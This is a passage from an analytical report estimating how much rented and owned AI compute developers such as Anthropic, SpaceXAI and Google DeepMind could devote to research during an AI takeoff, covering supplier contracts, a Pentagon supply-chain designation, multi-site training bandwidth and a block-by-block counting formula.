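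The closest real case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reported.

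The dispute briefly seemed to threaten Anthropic's compute. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation, he said that no company that did business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all large military contractors, so on a literal reading they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal designation was much narrower and applied to the use of Anthropic's models in military contracts. All three companies said they would keep offering the models to their other customers.

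The suppliers' later contracts are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April, after the designation. SpaceX signed in May, and during the same quarter it won more than $6 billion in government contracts for its Starshield satellite network, mostly from the Space Force, according to SiliconANGLE. Microsoft's contract with Anthropic began in November, two months after the appeals court upheld the designation. Companies with a lot of military business evidently did not expect to lose it by renting chips to Anthropic.

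The designation therefore threatened Anthropic's sales to the government and its contractors, and there is no public sign that any supplier held back chips because of it. But it shows how the US government could restrict a developer's access to compute without owning any. Nearly all of Anthropic's large suppliers also sell to the Pentagon. A clearly written rule against renting chips to a named company, if upheld by the courts, would affect all of them at once, so having several suppliers would not protect the company. A government that believed a takeoff had started would have far more reason to write such a rule than it had in February.

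### What owners have done so far

No owner is publicly known to have taken running chips back from a leading AI developer against the developer's wishes. SpaceX came closest to having the chance, because the June terms allowed it to give notice from August 2026, when chips were scarce and rents were rising. Instead, it rented Anthropic more chips and agreed not to give notice until 2027.

That record covers only seven months, during which SpaceX had more to gain from rent than from Grok. It supports counting Anthropic's SpaceX chips in full for a takeoff that ends by the spring of 2027. For a later or longer takeoff, they belong on a separate line of the estimate, because Anthropic will probably keep them, perhaps at a much higher price, but can be sure of them for only three months at a time. The chips it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft are more secure, because taking them back would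 require a breach, a suspension or a government order, and so far no supplier has used any of these against a large AI developer.

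## Whether a developer could turn all its rented chips to AI research at once

Chips that no supplier can take back help a developer in a takeoff only if it can use them for research. Anthropic's chips are in Indiana, in Memphis and at sites that Google and Microsoft run. They come from four designers, and some of them serve customers. A forecaster who counts all of them towards AI research assumes that Anthropic could switch the customer-serving chips to research. If the research includes one very large training run, the forecaster also assumes that Anthropic could combine chips across several sites.

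### Why one training run needs its chips close together

A language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each of many training steps, the chips process a batch of text, work out how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions, and make the change. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split each multiplication among several chips or give different layers of the model to different chips. The chips must then constantly exchange partial results within each step, and the slowest chip or cable delays the others. Microsoft stacks the racks at its Atlanta site in three dimensions to shorten the cables, because even tens of metres of extra fibre add a measurable delay, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

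Data parallelism needs much less communication. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model, processes its own part of the batch, and exchanges results with the other sites once per step.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what it would take to spread a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about 5 seconds. Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds per step for the sites to exchange updates, so that the exchange lengthens the run by at most 5%. A signal takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole network. At 16 bits per parameter, the update is about 1,150 trillion bits, which takes about 190 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second. The total is about 220 milliseconds,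 just inside the limit.

Distance is therefore a smaller problem than bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates the network's cost at only $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion for the data centres, excluding chips.

That network would have to exist before the takeoff began. A developer that rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX could not lay fibre between the three companies' buildings in a few months, and Epoch AI expects that even getting permits to build across state lines would be complicated. An ordinary business internet connection would be too slow. At 10 gigabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds, it could send a model's updates in under a second only if the model had no more than 560 million parameters.

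### Training across sites so far

Google has the longest public record of training across several sites. According to *Multicluster training*, Google trained its first Gemini model this way, with a copy of the model on each group of 4,096 TPUs. Epoch AI describes the buildings Google used for the later Gemini 2.5 as close together. Nvidia tested a similar method in 2025 on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

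Microsoft has gone furthest in building links for this purpose. A dedicated network joins its Fairwater site near Atlanta, which holds about 769,000 H100e (Epoch AI, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*), to the one in Wisconsin, which holds about 446,000 (Epoch AI, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*). In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The company's technical account, *Infinite scale* (2025), makes a more modest claim, that training has become a range of different workloads and the network lets Microsoft allocate them among the sites. The network would be useful for that even if no single training run ever spanned both sites.

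Epoch AI thinks OpenAI is probably a main user of both sites. If so, OpenAI has access to the best existing link between large sites. But Microsoft owns the chips at both ends and runs the network, so OpenAI could pool the chips only on Microsoft's terms.

The most useful result for a developer without such links came from Google DeepMind in April 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a method in which separate groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and exchange results only occasionally. A group that breaks down or falls behind does not stop the others. Douillard's team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have.

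The paper behind the announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), estimates the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across two data centres with one-second steps. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, conventional data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second, while the new method needs 3.3, or 0.84 with data compression. In tests of Gemma models, average accuracy was nearly the same with the new method (64.1%) as with conventional training (64.4%).

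A 12-billion-parameter model is tiny, though, compared with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters. If the bandwidth needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model of that size would need about 330 to 830 gigabits per second. That is about one channel on a pair of optical fibres, which can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, by Epoch AI's figures. The link is affordable, but it is much less certain that the method works as well on a model more than 100 times larger. The team also mixed two generations of chip in one run without losing accuracy, but both were Google TPUs. Training one model on TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs together would be harder, because each kind needs its own software and rounds numbers differently.

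Even much slower links may be enough. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that volunteers could technically train a frontier model over the public internet, even though home connections typically upload at only about 60 megabits per second. It also concludes that volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not have that problem.

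### Most research divides into smaller jobs

A developer may have little need to pool sites, because single sites are now so large. Epoch AI's figures imply that training Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of at the time, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the 30% utilisation Epoch AI assumes, the 1.02 million H100e at Abilene could do that many in about ten days, and the campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic in about two weeks. A run ten times larger would take Abilene about three months.

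Most other work in a takeoff divides easily:

- An experiment is usually a small training run of its own. A thousand experiments can run at ten sites as well as at one, although some ideas prove themselves only at a large scale, and testing those might take up a whole site.
- To generate training data, a model writes text or attempts tasks that another program grades. Each attempt is independent, and the result is a small file. The site does need a fresh copy of the model now and then. At 16 bits per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model takes just under two hours to send at 5 gigabits per second.
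- An AI researcher is a copy of a finished model, which needs a rack of chips at most. It exchanges text and code with the others, much as human colleagues in different offices do.

Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to generating data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts, because both are easier to spread out than the first stage of training.

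Pooling would still help in one case. If software improvements take effect only through a new training run, as the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model assumes, the length of that run limits the speed of a takeoff. Two equal sites training together could almost halve the run's length. A developer that cannot pool its sites has to accept the longer run or train a smaller model, while the rest of its chips run experiments.

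### Why SpaceX could not use Colossus 1 for Grok

SpaceX had a similar problem with chips it owned. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Ageing network equipment and a mixture of Nvidia chips made the problem worse. SpaceX then rented the site to Anthropic.

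The distance cannot be the whole explanation. A signal crosses 10 miles of fibre in about 0.08 milliseconds, 1/300 of the time it takes to cross Epoch AI's network. That delay would matter if SpaceX ran the campuses as one tightly connected machine, with parts of the same model copy at different sites. If each site held a full copy, the delay should hardly matter, unless the old equipment could not carry enough data.

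The mixture of chips is similarly limited as an explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* draws on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which counted roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s at the site. When all three types share a training step, the fast GB200s finish early and wait for the others. The bank also put xAI's utilisation at 11%, against 40% or more at Meta and Google.

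Faster chips waiting for slower ones could explain only a small part of that gap. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so only the GB200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, would have to wait. If they ran at the speed of an H100, the site would have the computing power of 220,000 H100e instead of about 250,000, a loss of 12%. Poor networking, immature software or too little work must account for far more of the gap, unless the 11% measures something different. The story is better evidence that a hurriedly built cluster is hard to use than that mixed chips or 10 miles of cable make pooling impossible.

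Anthropic wanted the site mainly to serve its customers, and the faults matter less for that because each request uses only a few chips. For the same reason, they matter less for generating training data and running AI researchers, so Colossus 1 would be useful in a takeoff, though not for one large training run. Anthropic also rents newer chips from SpaceX. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the May agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs, about 105,000 more than Colossus 1 contains. The extra GPUs are presumably at Colossus 2, where all the chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and better suited to training.

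### Anthropic's software for four kinds of chip

Anthropic told investors that it has a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work to run on which chips. Forlini reports that the software covers Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs at several cloud companies, and took "years of significant investment to build".

This is strong evidence that Anthropic could redirect its chips. It already assigns work to four kinds of chip every day, so it would not have to invent a way of doing so during a takeoff. If one supplier took chips back, Anthropic could also move its most urgent work to another supplier's chips.

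Forlini's account is much weaker evidence for pooling, because it describes sending one job to Trainium and another to TPUs, not using both kinds of chip to train the same model. Anthropic's total fleet is therefore a fair guide to how many experiments it could run, but a poor guide to how large a single model it could train.

The years of work also suggest how hard it would be for another developer to catch up. OpenAI, for example, is only now moving beyond Nvidia chips. This evidence may overstate the difficulty, since a prospectus is written to impress investors, and building the whole system took longer than adding one more kind of chip would. Even so, a developer that suddenly received 500,000 chips of a kind it had never used would probably get little research out of them for months.

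### How much there is to redirect

Most of Anthropic's compute already goes to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, less than a third of it for serving customers. Kahn gives $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing, which alone exceeds Downing's total.

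Downing's total fits the other evidence better. Forlini reports a compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter. Subtracting that from Downing's total leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter, which is plausible for a fast-growing company. With Kahn's numbers, the first quarter would come to $6.5 billion, more than the second. The $9.7 billion probably includes salaries and other research costs.

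On these figures, about 27% of compute spending went to serving customers. If the chips for both uses cost about the same, moving all the customer-serving chips to research would raise research compute by 37%, and moving half would raise it by 18%. The customer share of spending has probably risen since, because Anthropic rented Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers. If that share were now 40%, moving all those chips would raise research compute by 67%.

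### What would slow the move

**The supply contract** is a small obstacle for most chips. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI choose what work to run. But some of Anthropic's capacity is set aside for particular uses. When Anthropic announced its April 2026 agreement with Amazon, it planned to use part of the new capacity for Claude in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling AI models. The agreement also included more capacity for serving customers in Asia and Europe. Chips used for partner-hosted inference were probably about a tenth of Anthropic's fleet in 2025, and Anthropic might have to negotiate for weeks or months to get them back for research.

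**Promises to customers** are also fairly weak. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, according to Kahn, or about two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. That amount should grow, because Anthropic is trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

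Before it rented Colossus 1, Anthropic cut subscribers' usage at peak hours and limited how many requests businesses could send, Tom's Hardware reported. Such limits take effect within days. Cutting off large business customers would take longer, because many have built Claude into their own products and would need time to switch. Anthropic would also be slow to win them back.

**Lost revenue** takes months to matter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.96 billion and its compute costs as $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. If Anthropic had moved half the chips that serve its customers to research and lost half its revenue, the remaining $8.5 billion would have fallen $1.4 billion short of the compute bill, before salaries and other costs. Its cash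 reserves could cover a gap of that size for years, even after allowing for larger bills in 2027. It could also lose less than half its revenue by first moving chips that serve free users and the least profitable work.

OpenAI would find it harder to go without revenue from customers because of its large payments to Oracle. If it cut them off, it might have to raise more money within months, though investors who believed a takeoff had begun might be eager to provide it.

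**Engineering time** for switching chips to research depends on their new job. Chips that serve Claude already run the right software for generating training data or running AI researchers, so Anthropic could switch them within days. Experiments need training software and training data at the site. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens, the size Epoch AI gives for Llama 4 Behemoth, is perhaps 120 terabytes and would take a little over two days to copy at 5 gigabits per second. Getting training to run well on machines that have only served customers would probably take some weeks. Some chips, such as the Cerebras chips that OpenAI rents to answer requests quickly, would never be much use for training.

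No large developer is publicly known to have switched most of the chips that serve its customers to research, so the times in the table are rough judgements.

| Obstacle | Likely delay | Where it is worst |
|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | None for most chips | Weeks to months for chips that run models for a supplier's own customers |
| Promises to customers | Days for free users and subscribers | One to three months for large businesses with contracts |
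| Lost revenue | None at first | Months, for a developer with large bills and little cash |
| Engineering, same kind of chip | Days for data generation and AI researchers | Weeks for training experiments |
| Engineering, a new kind of chip | Months | A year or more for full performance |

Most of these delays can run at the same time. Anthropic could probably move half of the chips that serve its customers to research within about a month of deciding to, and most of the rest within three months. If a takeoff lasts a year, that is soon enough to count most of them as research compute. If it lasts six months, a forecaster should count them for about half to two-thirds of the period.

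It is less clear whether a developer would want to do this. AI models that can do research can also do much other valuable work, so customers would pay more for each chip-hour just as research needed it most. The developer would have to give up that revenue while its rivals were willing to take it. But by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warns that the company would lose to rivals without it. A company that believed this would probably give up a lot of revenue, at least for a few months.

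### Whether two developers could combine their fleets

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e, 68% more than OpenAI alone. If two leading developers could combine their fleets during a takeoff, the leader's share of the world's compute would jump even without new chips.

Renting is the quickest way for a developer to get another company's chips. Under the May 2026 agreements, SpaceX's chips passed to Anthropic within about two months, and neither company had to show the other its research. But renting only works if the company giving up its chips wants the rent more than it wants to compete, which is less likely once a takeoff has started.

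Joint research under an emergency agreement would be slower. Contracts such as OpenAI's with CoreWeave forbid the customer to pass machines on without the supplier's consent. The two developers could avoid that by each running part of the work on its own chips, but they would then have to share code and model designs. Competition law is another obstacle. The Defense Production Act allows rival companies to cooperate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust claims, but the process can take months. The US government declared Covid-19 a national emergency in March 2020, and its agreement with companies on making and distributing medical supplies took effect that August. Software would add to the delay, because the two fleets consist largely of different kinds of chip.

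A government order under the Defense Production Act could reach the chips within weeks. But it would not make two competing research teams work well together, and the government would need people who could run both fleets.

A merger is the slowest route. In the United States, companies must normally wait at least 30 days after notifying the competition authorities before they can complete a large deal, and a detailed investigation can add many months. Microsoft announced its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in January 2022 and completed it in October 2023, after regulators in several countries had objected. A merger of two leading AI developers would probably face at least as much scrutiny. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was easier because Elon Musk controlled both companies.

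For a takeoff of a year or less, a forecaster can leave out mergers and treat joint research as an unlikely addition in the second half of the period. Of the forms of pooling, only a new rental agreement between rivals could plausibly change the leader's compute within the first few months. Its effect depends on which companies have chips to spare. At the end of 2026 that is mainly SpaceX, which has already rented many of its chips to Anthropic and Google.

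## Working out one developer's figure for a takeoff estimate

A takeoff estimate needs the number of H100e a developer can use for AI research at a given moment. That number depends on contract terms and on how long it takes to move chips away from customers, both of which vary by supplier. A forecaster can therefore estimate it contract by contract and add up the results.

### The formula

Divide the fleet into blocks, so that each block contains chips the developer holds on the same terms. The developer's research compute on any day of the takeoff is then:

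R(t) = C₁ × p₁(t) × f₁(t) + C₂ × p₂(t) × f₂(t) + …

- t is the number of days since the takeoff began.
- R(t) is the developer's research compute on day t, in H100e.
- C is the size of a block in H100e, and the small numbers identify the blocks.
- p(t) is the probability that the developer still holds the block on day t. For chips that are not yet running, it is the probability that they have arrived by then and that the developer still holds them.
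- f(t) is the fraction of the block that could be doing research on day t if the developer still holds it. It includes the part that was already doing research when the takeoff began.

A block of 100,000 H100e adds 40,000 H100e to the total if it has an 80% chance of still being there and half its chips are free for research.

Leaving out f gives the developer's total compute, H(t), which is the figure to compare with a share such as Dean's 15–20% for the leader. Dean later divides that share between research and other work, so putting R(t) into his model would subtract the customers' chips twice.

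R(t) is an average over possible outcomes, and it is correct even if one event, such as a government order, could end several contracts at once. But this shared risk makes very bad outcomes more likely, which the average does not show, so it is worth redoing the sum twice, once with the least certain block counted in full and once with it removed.

### Anthropic in mid-2026

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's fleet at 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. Project Rainier's Indiana campus added about 200,000 in the first half of 2026, and Colossus 1 added about 280,000, for a total of about 1.67 million.

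Suppose a takeoff began on 1 July 2026 and no new chips arrived afterwards. Each cell in the table gives p × f for a block on that day, and the last row gives the sum in H100e.

| Block | Size, H100e | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Amazon, Google and other clouds | 1.27 million | 1 × 0.80 | 1 × 0.90 | 0.99 × 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.95 |
| Partner-hosted inference | 0.12 million | 1 × 0 | 1 × 0 | 0.99 × 0.50 | 0.95 × 0.95 |
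| Colossus 1 | 0.28 million | 1 × 0.10 | 1 × 0.50 | 0.99 × 0.90 | 0.70 × 0.95 |
| **Research compute** | | **1.04 million** | **1.28 million** | **1.50 million** | **1.44 million** |

The probabilities are judgements. Anthropic's cloud contracts run for years, so they get 95% after a year, and the other 5% covers a breach, a suspension or a government order. Under the June terms, SpaceX could not have taken its chips back before early November, about day 125, so Colossus 1 is nearly certain to still be available on day 90. The 70% for day 365 reflects that SpaceX might want the chips during a takeoff but also depends on the rent. Amazon and Google have separate contracts but share a row because splitting them would matter only if the forecaster trusted one more than the other.

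The fractions start from how Anthropic was using its chips. Serving customers took about 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The same share of the 1.39 million H100e outside Colossus 1 is about 375,000, of which partner-hosted inference accounts for some 120,000. The remaining 255,000 are a fifth of the first block, so four-fifths of that block was already used for research. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers, so the research fraction for that block starts at a tenth. The later fractions assume that Anthropic could move half the chips serving customers to research in a month and most of the rest in three, but would keep about a twentieth for customers it could not drop.

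Research compute rises 44% in 90 days with no new chips. Anthropic would have had an average of about 1.32 million H100e for research over a 90-day takeoff and 1.43 million over a one-year takeoff. Most of the gain comes in the first three months, so how soon the developer decides to switch matters more in a short takeoff than in a long one.

Colossus 1 contributes 186,000 H100e to the figure for day 365, but Anthropic would have either all of the site or none of it. Its research compute would be 1.52 million H100e with the site and 1.25 million without it.

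The 1.67 million is a floor in the sense that it counts only two easily identified groups of the chips Anthropic added in early 2026. But the starting figure for December 2025 could be too high. If it were 842,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval, the total would be 1.32 million. That uncertainty is larger than all of Colossus 1.

### What happens if SpaceX takes Colossus 1 back

If SpaceX took Colossus 1 back, Anthropic's compute would fall by a sixth, from 1.67 million to 1.39 million H100e, and the compute of SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI, would rise from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million. Anthropic would go from having one and a half times as much compute as SpaceXAI to having about the same amount.

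Moving a sixth of Anthropic's compute to SpaceXAI is enough to close the gap between them, because each H100e moved takes one from Anthropic and adds one to SpaceXAI. The gap was 570,000 H100e, so moving half of that, 285,000, closes it. If the same chips had gone to a third company, Anthropic would still have been 26% ahead of SpaceXAI.

The count probably overstates what SpaceXAI would gain, because SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for Grok. If the site were worth only half its nominal capacity to SpaceXAI, Anthropic would keep a lead of about 10%.

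It also understates how much Anthropic had rented. The June agreements also covered about 105,000 GPUs beyond those at Colossus 1. If these are Blackwell chips, they equal another 265,000 H100e. With all of them delivered, Anthropic would then have had 1.94 million H100e in mid-2026, 2.3 times SpaceXAI's 850,000. If SpaceX took everything back, Anthropic would again have 1.39 million and SpaceXAI 1.4 million. Renting more from SpaceX makes Anthropic's lead look larger, but it also makes more of that lead depend on SpaceX.

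### Adding the October agreements

Anthropic's October prospectus gives a price for its enlarged SpaceX agreements, about $3.1 billion a month from December, but no number of chips. One way to estimate the number is from the June agreements, which provided about 545,000 H100e for $1.25 billion a month, or $3.14 per H100e-hour. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent 1.35 million H100e, and at the $4.50 that Google probably pays SpaceX, 940,000. If Anthropic kept the June price for the June chips and paid $4.50 for the rest, it would get about 1.1 million.

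SpaceX's own capacity makes the top of that range unlikely. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, bringing the total with Colossus 1 to 2.1 million. Google rents about 280,000 of that, and the smaller developer Reflection AI pays enough for about 50,000. If Anthropic had 1.1 million, SpaceXAI would have about 640,000 left, roughly what it had at the end of 2025. Giving Anthropic 1.35 million would leave SpaceXAI only 400,000, which is hard to reconcile with SpaceX training Grok there.

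Replacing Colossus 1 with 1.1 million H100e raises Anthropic's total from 1.67 million to about 2.5 million. Anthropic's spending can be used as a rough check. Cape Fear Advisors found that $5 billion of the nearly $10 billion it spent in the third quarter went to short-term compute. If the other $4.9 billion bought capacity at the $1.70 an hour OpenAI paid in 2025, and the short-term compute cost between $3.14 and $4.50 an hour, Anthropic had an average of 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e over the quarter. That is a plausible halfway point between 1.67 million in June and 2.5 million in December.

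Some outsiders expect far more. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on The Information's reporting, puts Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. At the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 5 gigawatts would be 4.3 million H100e. The 2.5 million figure is cautious because it leaves out what Amazon, Google and Microsoft delivered in the second half of the year. But 4.3 million requires nearly all the planned sites to have opened on time, which few developers have managed.

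A forecaster would also add the TPUs that Anthropic leases directly. Epoch AI reported in August that the racks had begun to arrive and would come in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. If the stages are evenly spaced, about 0.4 million of the 1.4 million H100e would be in place by the end of 2026 and the rest by autumn 2027.

The next table applies these figures to a takeoff that begins on 1 January 2027. It gives total compute, H(t), because nobody outside Anthropic knows how the company divides the newer chips between research and customers.

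| Block | Size, H100e | Running on 1 January 2027 | Chance of holding it a year later | Expected a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long cloud contracts | 1.39 million | 1.39 million | 95% | 1.32 million |
| SpaceX | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 70% | 0.77 million |
| Leased TPUs already installed | 0.4 million | 0.4 million | 95% | 0.38 million |
| Leased TPUs due in 2027 | 1.0 million | none | 80% | 0.80 million |
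| **Total** | | **2.9 million** | | **3.3 million** |

If the new TPUs arrive on schedule, the total reaches about 3.0 million H100e on day 30 and 3.2 million on day 90, since SpaceX cannot lawfully take back any of its chips before April. After a year the expected total is 3.3 million, even with a 30% chance of losing SpaceX's chips, because the new TPUs add more than the expected loss. If Anthropic did lose those chips, it would have about 2.5 million H100e after a year, less than it started with. The loss would come in the spring or early summer, before many of the new TPUs had arrived.

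SpaceX's chips made up a sixth of the floor in mid-2026. In 2027 they make up well over a third of the cautious count, or a quarter if the total is 4.3 million, so the probability assigned to them matters more.

The table can omit most of Anthropic's other uncertain commitments. Cape Fear Advisors counted $213.8 billion in commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that can be terminated. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027.

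### Google, from the owner's side

Google owns its chips, so nobody can take them away and p is close to 1 for every block. The uncertain part is f, because most of Google's chips are busy with something other than its AI lab. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 divide the 3.42 million H100e that Google had running as follows:

| Use | H100e | How Google could move it to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
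| DeepMind, for research, training and running Gemini | 1.58 million | Already there |
| Cloud customers, including Anthropic | 1.1 million | By not renewing contracts |
| Google's other products, such as search, advertising and maps | 0.74 million | By an internal decision |

Google would regain its customers' compute slowly if it stopped renewing their contracts. Suppose Anthropic holds 300,000 of the customers' H100e, which Google could not lawfully take back until 2033, and the other 800,000 are on three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates. Google would get back about 3% of the 800,000 in 30 days, 8% in 90 days and a third in a year. DeepMind's total would grow from 1.58 million to 1.65 million after 90 days and 1.85 million after a year. With one-year contracts, the total would reach 1.78 million after 90 days and 2.38 million after a year.

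Google could more quickly reassign the chips that run its own products. Turning over a quarter of them would give DeepMind another 185,000 H100e, nearly three times what it would get from three-year contracts expiring over 90 days, and no customer could object. Google would lose some of the advertising revenue that pays for much of what it builds, so its management would have to believe that a takeoff was worth more than the lost revenue.

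DeepMind's starting figure could be anywhere from 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e. In the three-year case, DeepMind would gain 270,000 H100e if Google refused to renew customer contracts for a year, much less than the 1.54 million H100e spanned by that range. A forecaster would learn more from a better estimate of DeepMind's present share than from Google's customer contracts.

### How much the method of counting matters

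The three methods give very different inputs for the same companies.

| Method | Anthropic, mid-2026 | SpaceXAI, mid-2026 | Google DeepMind, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by owner | almost none | 1.4 million | 5.0 million |
| Count by user | 1.67 million | 1.1 million | 1.58 million |
| Count by user, a year after owners start taking back what they lawfully can | 1.39 million | 1.4 million | 1.85 to 2.4 million |

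How much these differences change a takeoff forecast depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. Suppose speed rises with the square root of compute, so that four times the chips double it. A developer that loses a sixth of its chips would then slow down by about 9%, and a one-year takeoff would last about five weeks longer. If speed rose in proportion to compute, it would last about ten weeks longer. Either delay is small compared with the range of takeoff forecasts, most of which run from six months to two years.

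Better software can also make up for the missing chips. Halving the computing a developer's software needs for the same result has the same effect as doubling its chips, and having a sixth fewer chips cancels about a quarter of one such doubling. If software efficiency doubled every two months during a takeoff, the developer would make up the loss in about 16 days. Over a takeoff with five or ten doublings, the loss would barely change the final level of capability.

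The larger errors in the table do change the takeoff estimate. Under the square-root rule, crediting DeepMind with all 5.0 million H100e that Google owns, instead of 1.58 million, would make its research almost 1.8 times as fast and shorten a one-year takeoff to under seven months. Counting by owner gives Anthropic almost no compute and therefore almost no takeoff, even though Anthropic trains some of the best models in the world.

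Moving a sixth of a developer's chips also matters in a race between near equals. If two developers started level and one had 1.5 times the other's compute, the one with more would work about 23% faster under the same rule and be about ten weeks ahead after a year. Moving a sixth of its chips to the rival at the start would remove that lead entirely. SpaceXAI's models trail Anthropic's, so equal compute would not make those two companies equal. OpenAI and DeepMind are closer to each other. At the end of 2025, moving 80,000 H100e from one to the other would have made them level.

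The method makes almost no difference for some questions. A forecaster estimating when AI research will speed up across the industry can ignore who holds a chip, as long as some capable developer is using it for research. The method also matters little if every large contract outlasts the takeoff, because the count by user then stays correct throughout.

### Common errors

An estimate that counts a developer's compute commitments as installed chips usually gives it more chips than its current bills could pay for or its known sites could power. For example, Forlini counted $542–567 billion of compute commitments for Anthropic, which would last about 25 years at the company's spending rate in the second quarter of 2026. If that were one year's spending at $1.70 per H100e-hour, it would be enough to rent 36 to 38 million H100e, nearly twice all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

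SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e and Anthropic's 1.67 million both include Colossus 1, so adding them counts its chips twice and overstates what the two labs use by 280,000 H100e. An older Epoch AI estimate of owners' fleets included the chips that Microsoft rented to OpenAI and that Amazon and Google rented to Anthropic. Adding the labs' fleets to that estimate would repeat the mistake on a larger scale. Company shares that add up to more than 100% are a sign of double counting, but smaller overlaps can leave the total below 100%.

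Counting a parent company's whole fleet of AI chips as its lab's is a mistake that triples the figure for DeepMind and more than doubles it for Meta's lab. An estimate makes this mistake if it leaves no AI chips for the parent's other work, such as Google's search engine, advertising and cloud business.

**Holding a share fixed for years.** A forecast with this error has the developer's compute growing at exactly the same rate as the world's every year. But growth rates differ between developers. Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's has been growing about threefold a year. OpenAI had 1.46 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If compute grew as fast as spending, Anthropic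 would catch up about 16 months later, in the spring of 2027. It may take longer, since some of Anthropic's new spending went on expensive short-term chips.

Dividing a developer's current fleet by an older world total overstates its share. Anthropic's 1.67 million H100e in mid-2026 is 8% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, which would be a gain on its earlier 6%. But the world's stock has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so by mid-2026 it was about 32 million, and Anthropic's share was 5%. Anthropic was spending several times as much as a year earlier, so its share is unlikely to have fallen, which is another sign that 1.67 million is too low.
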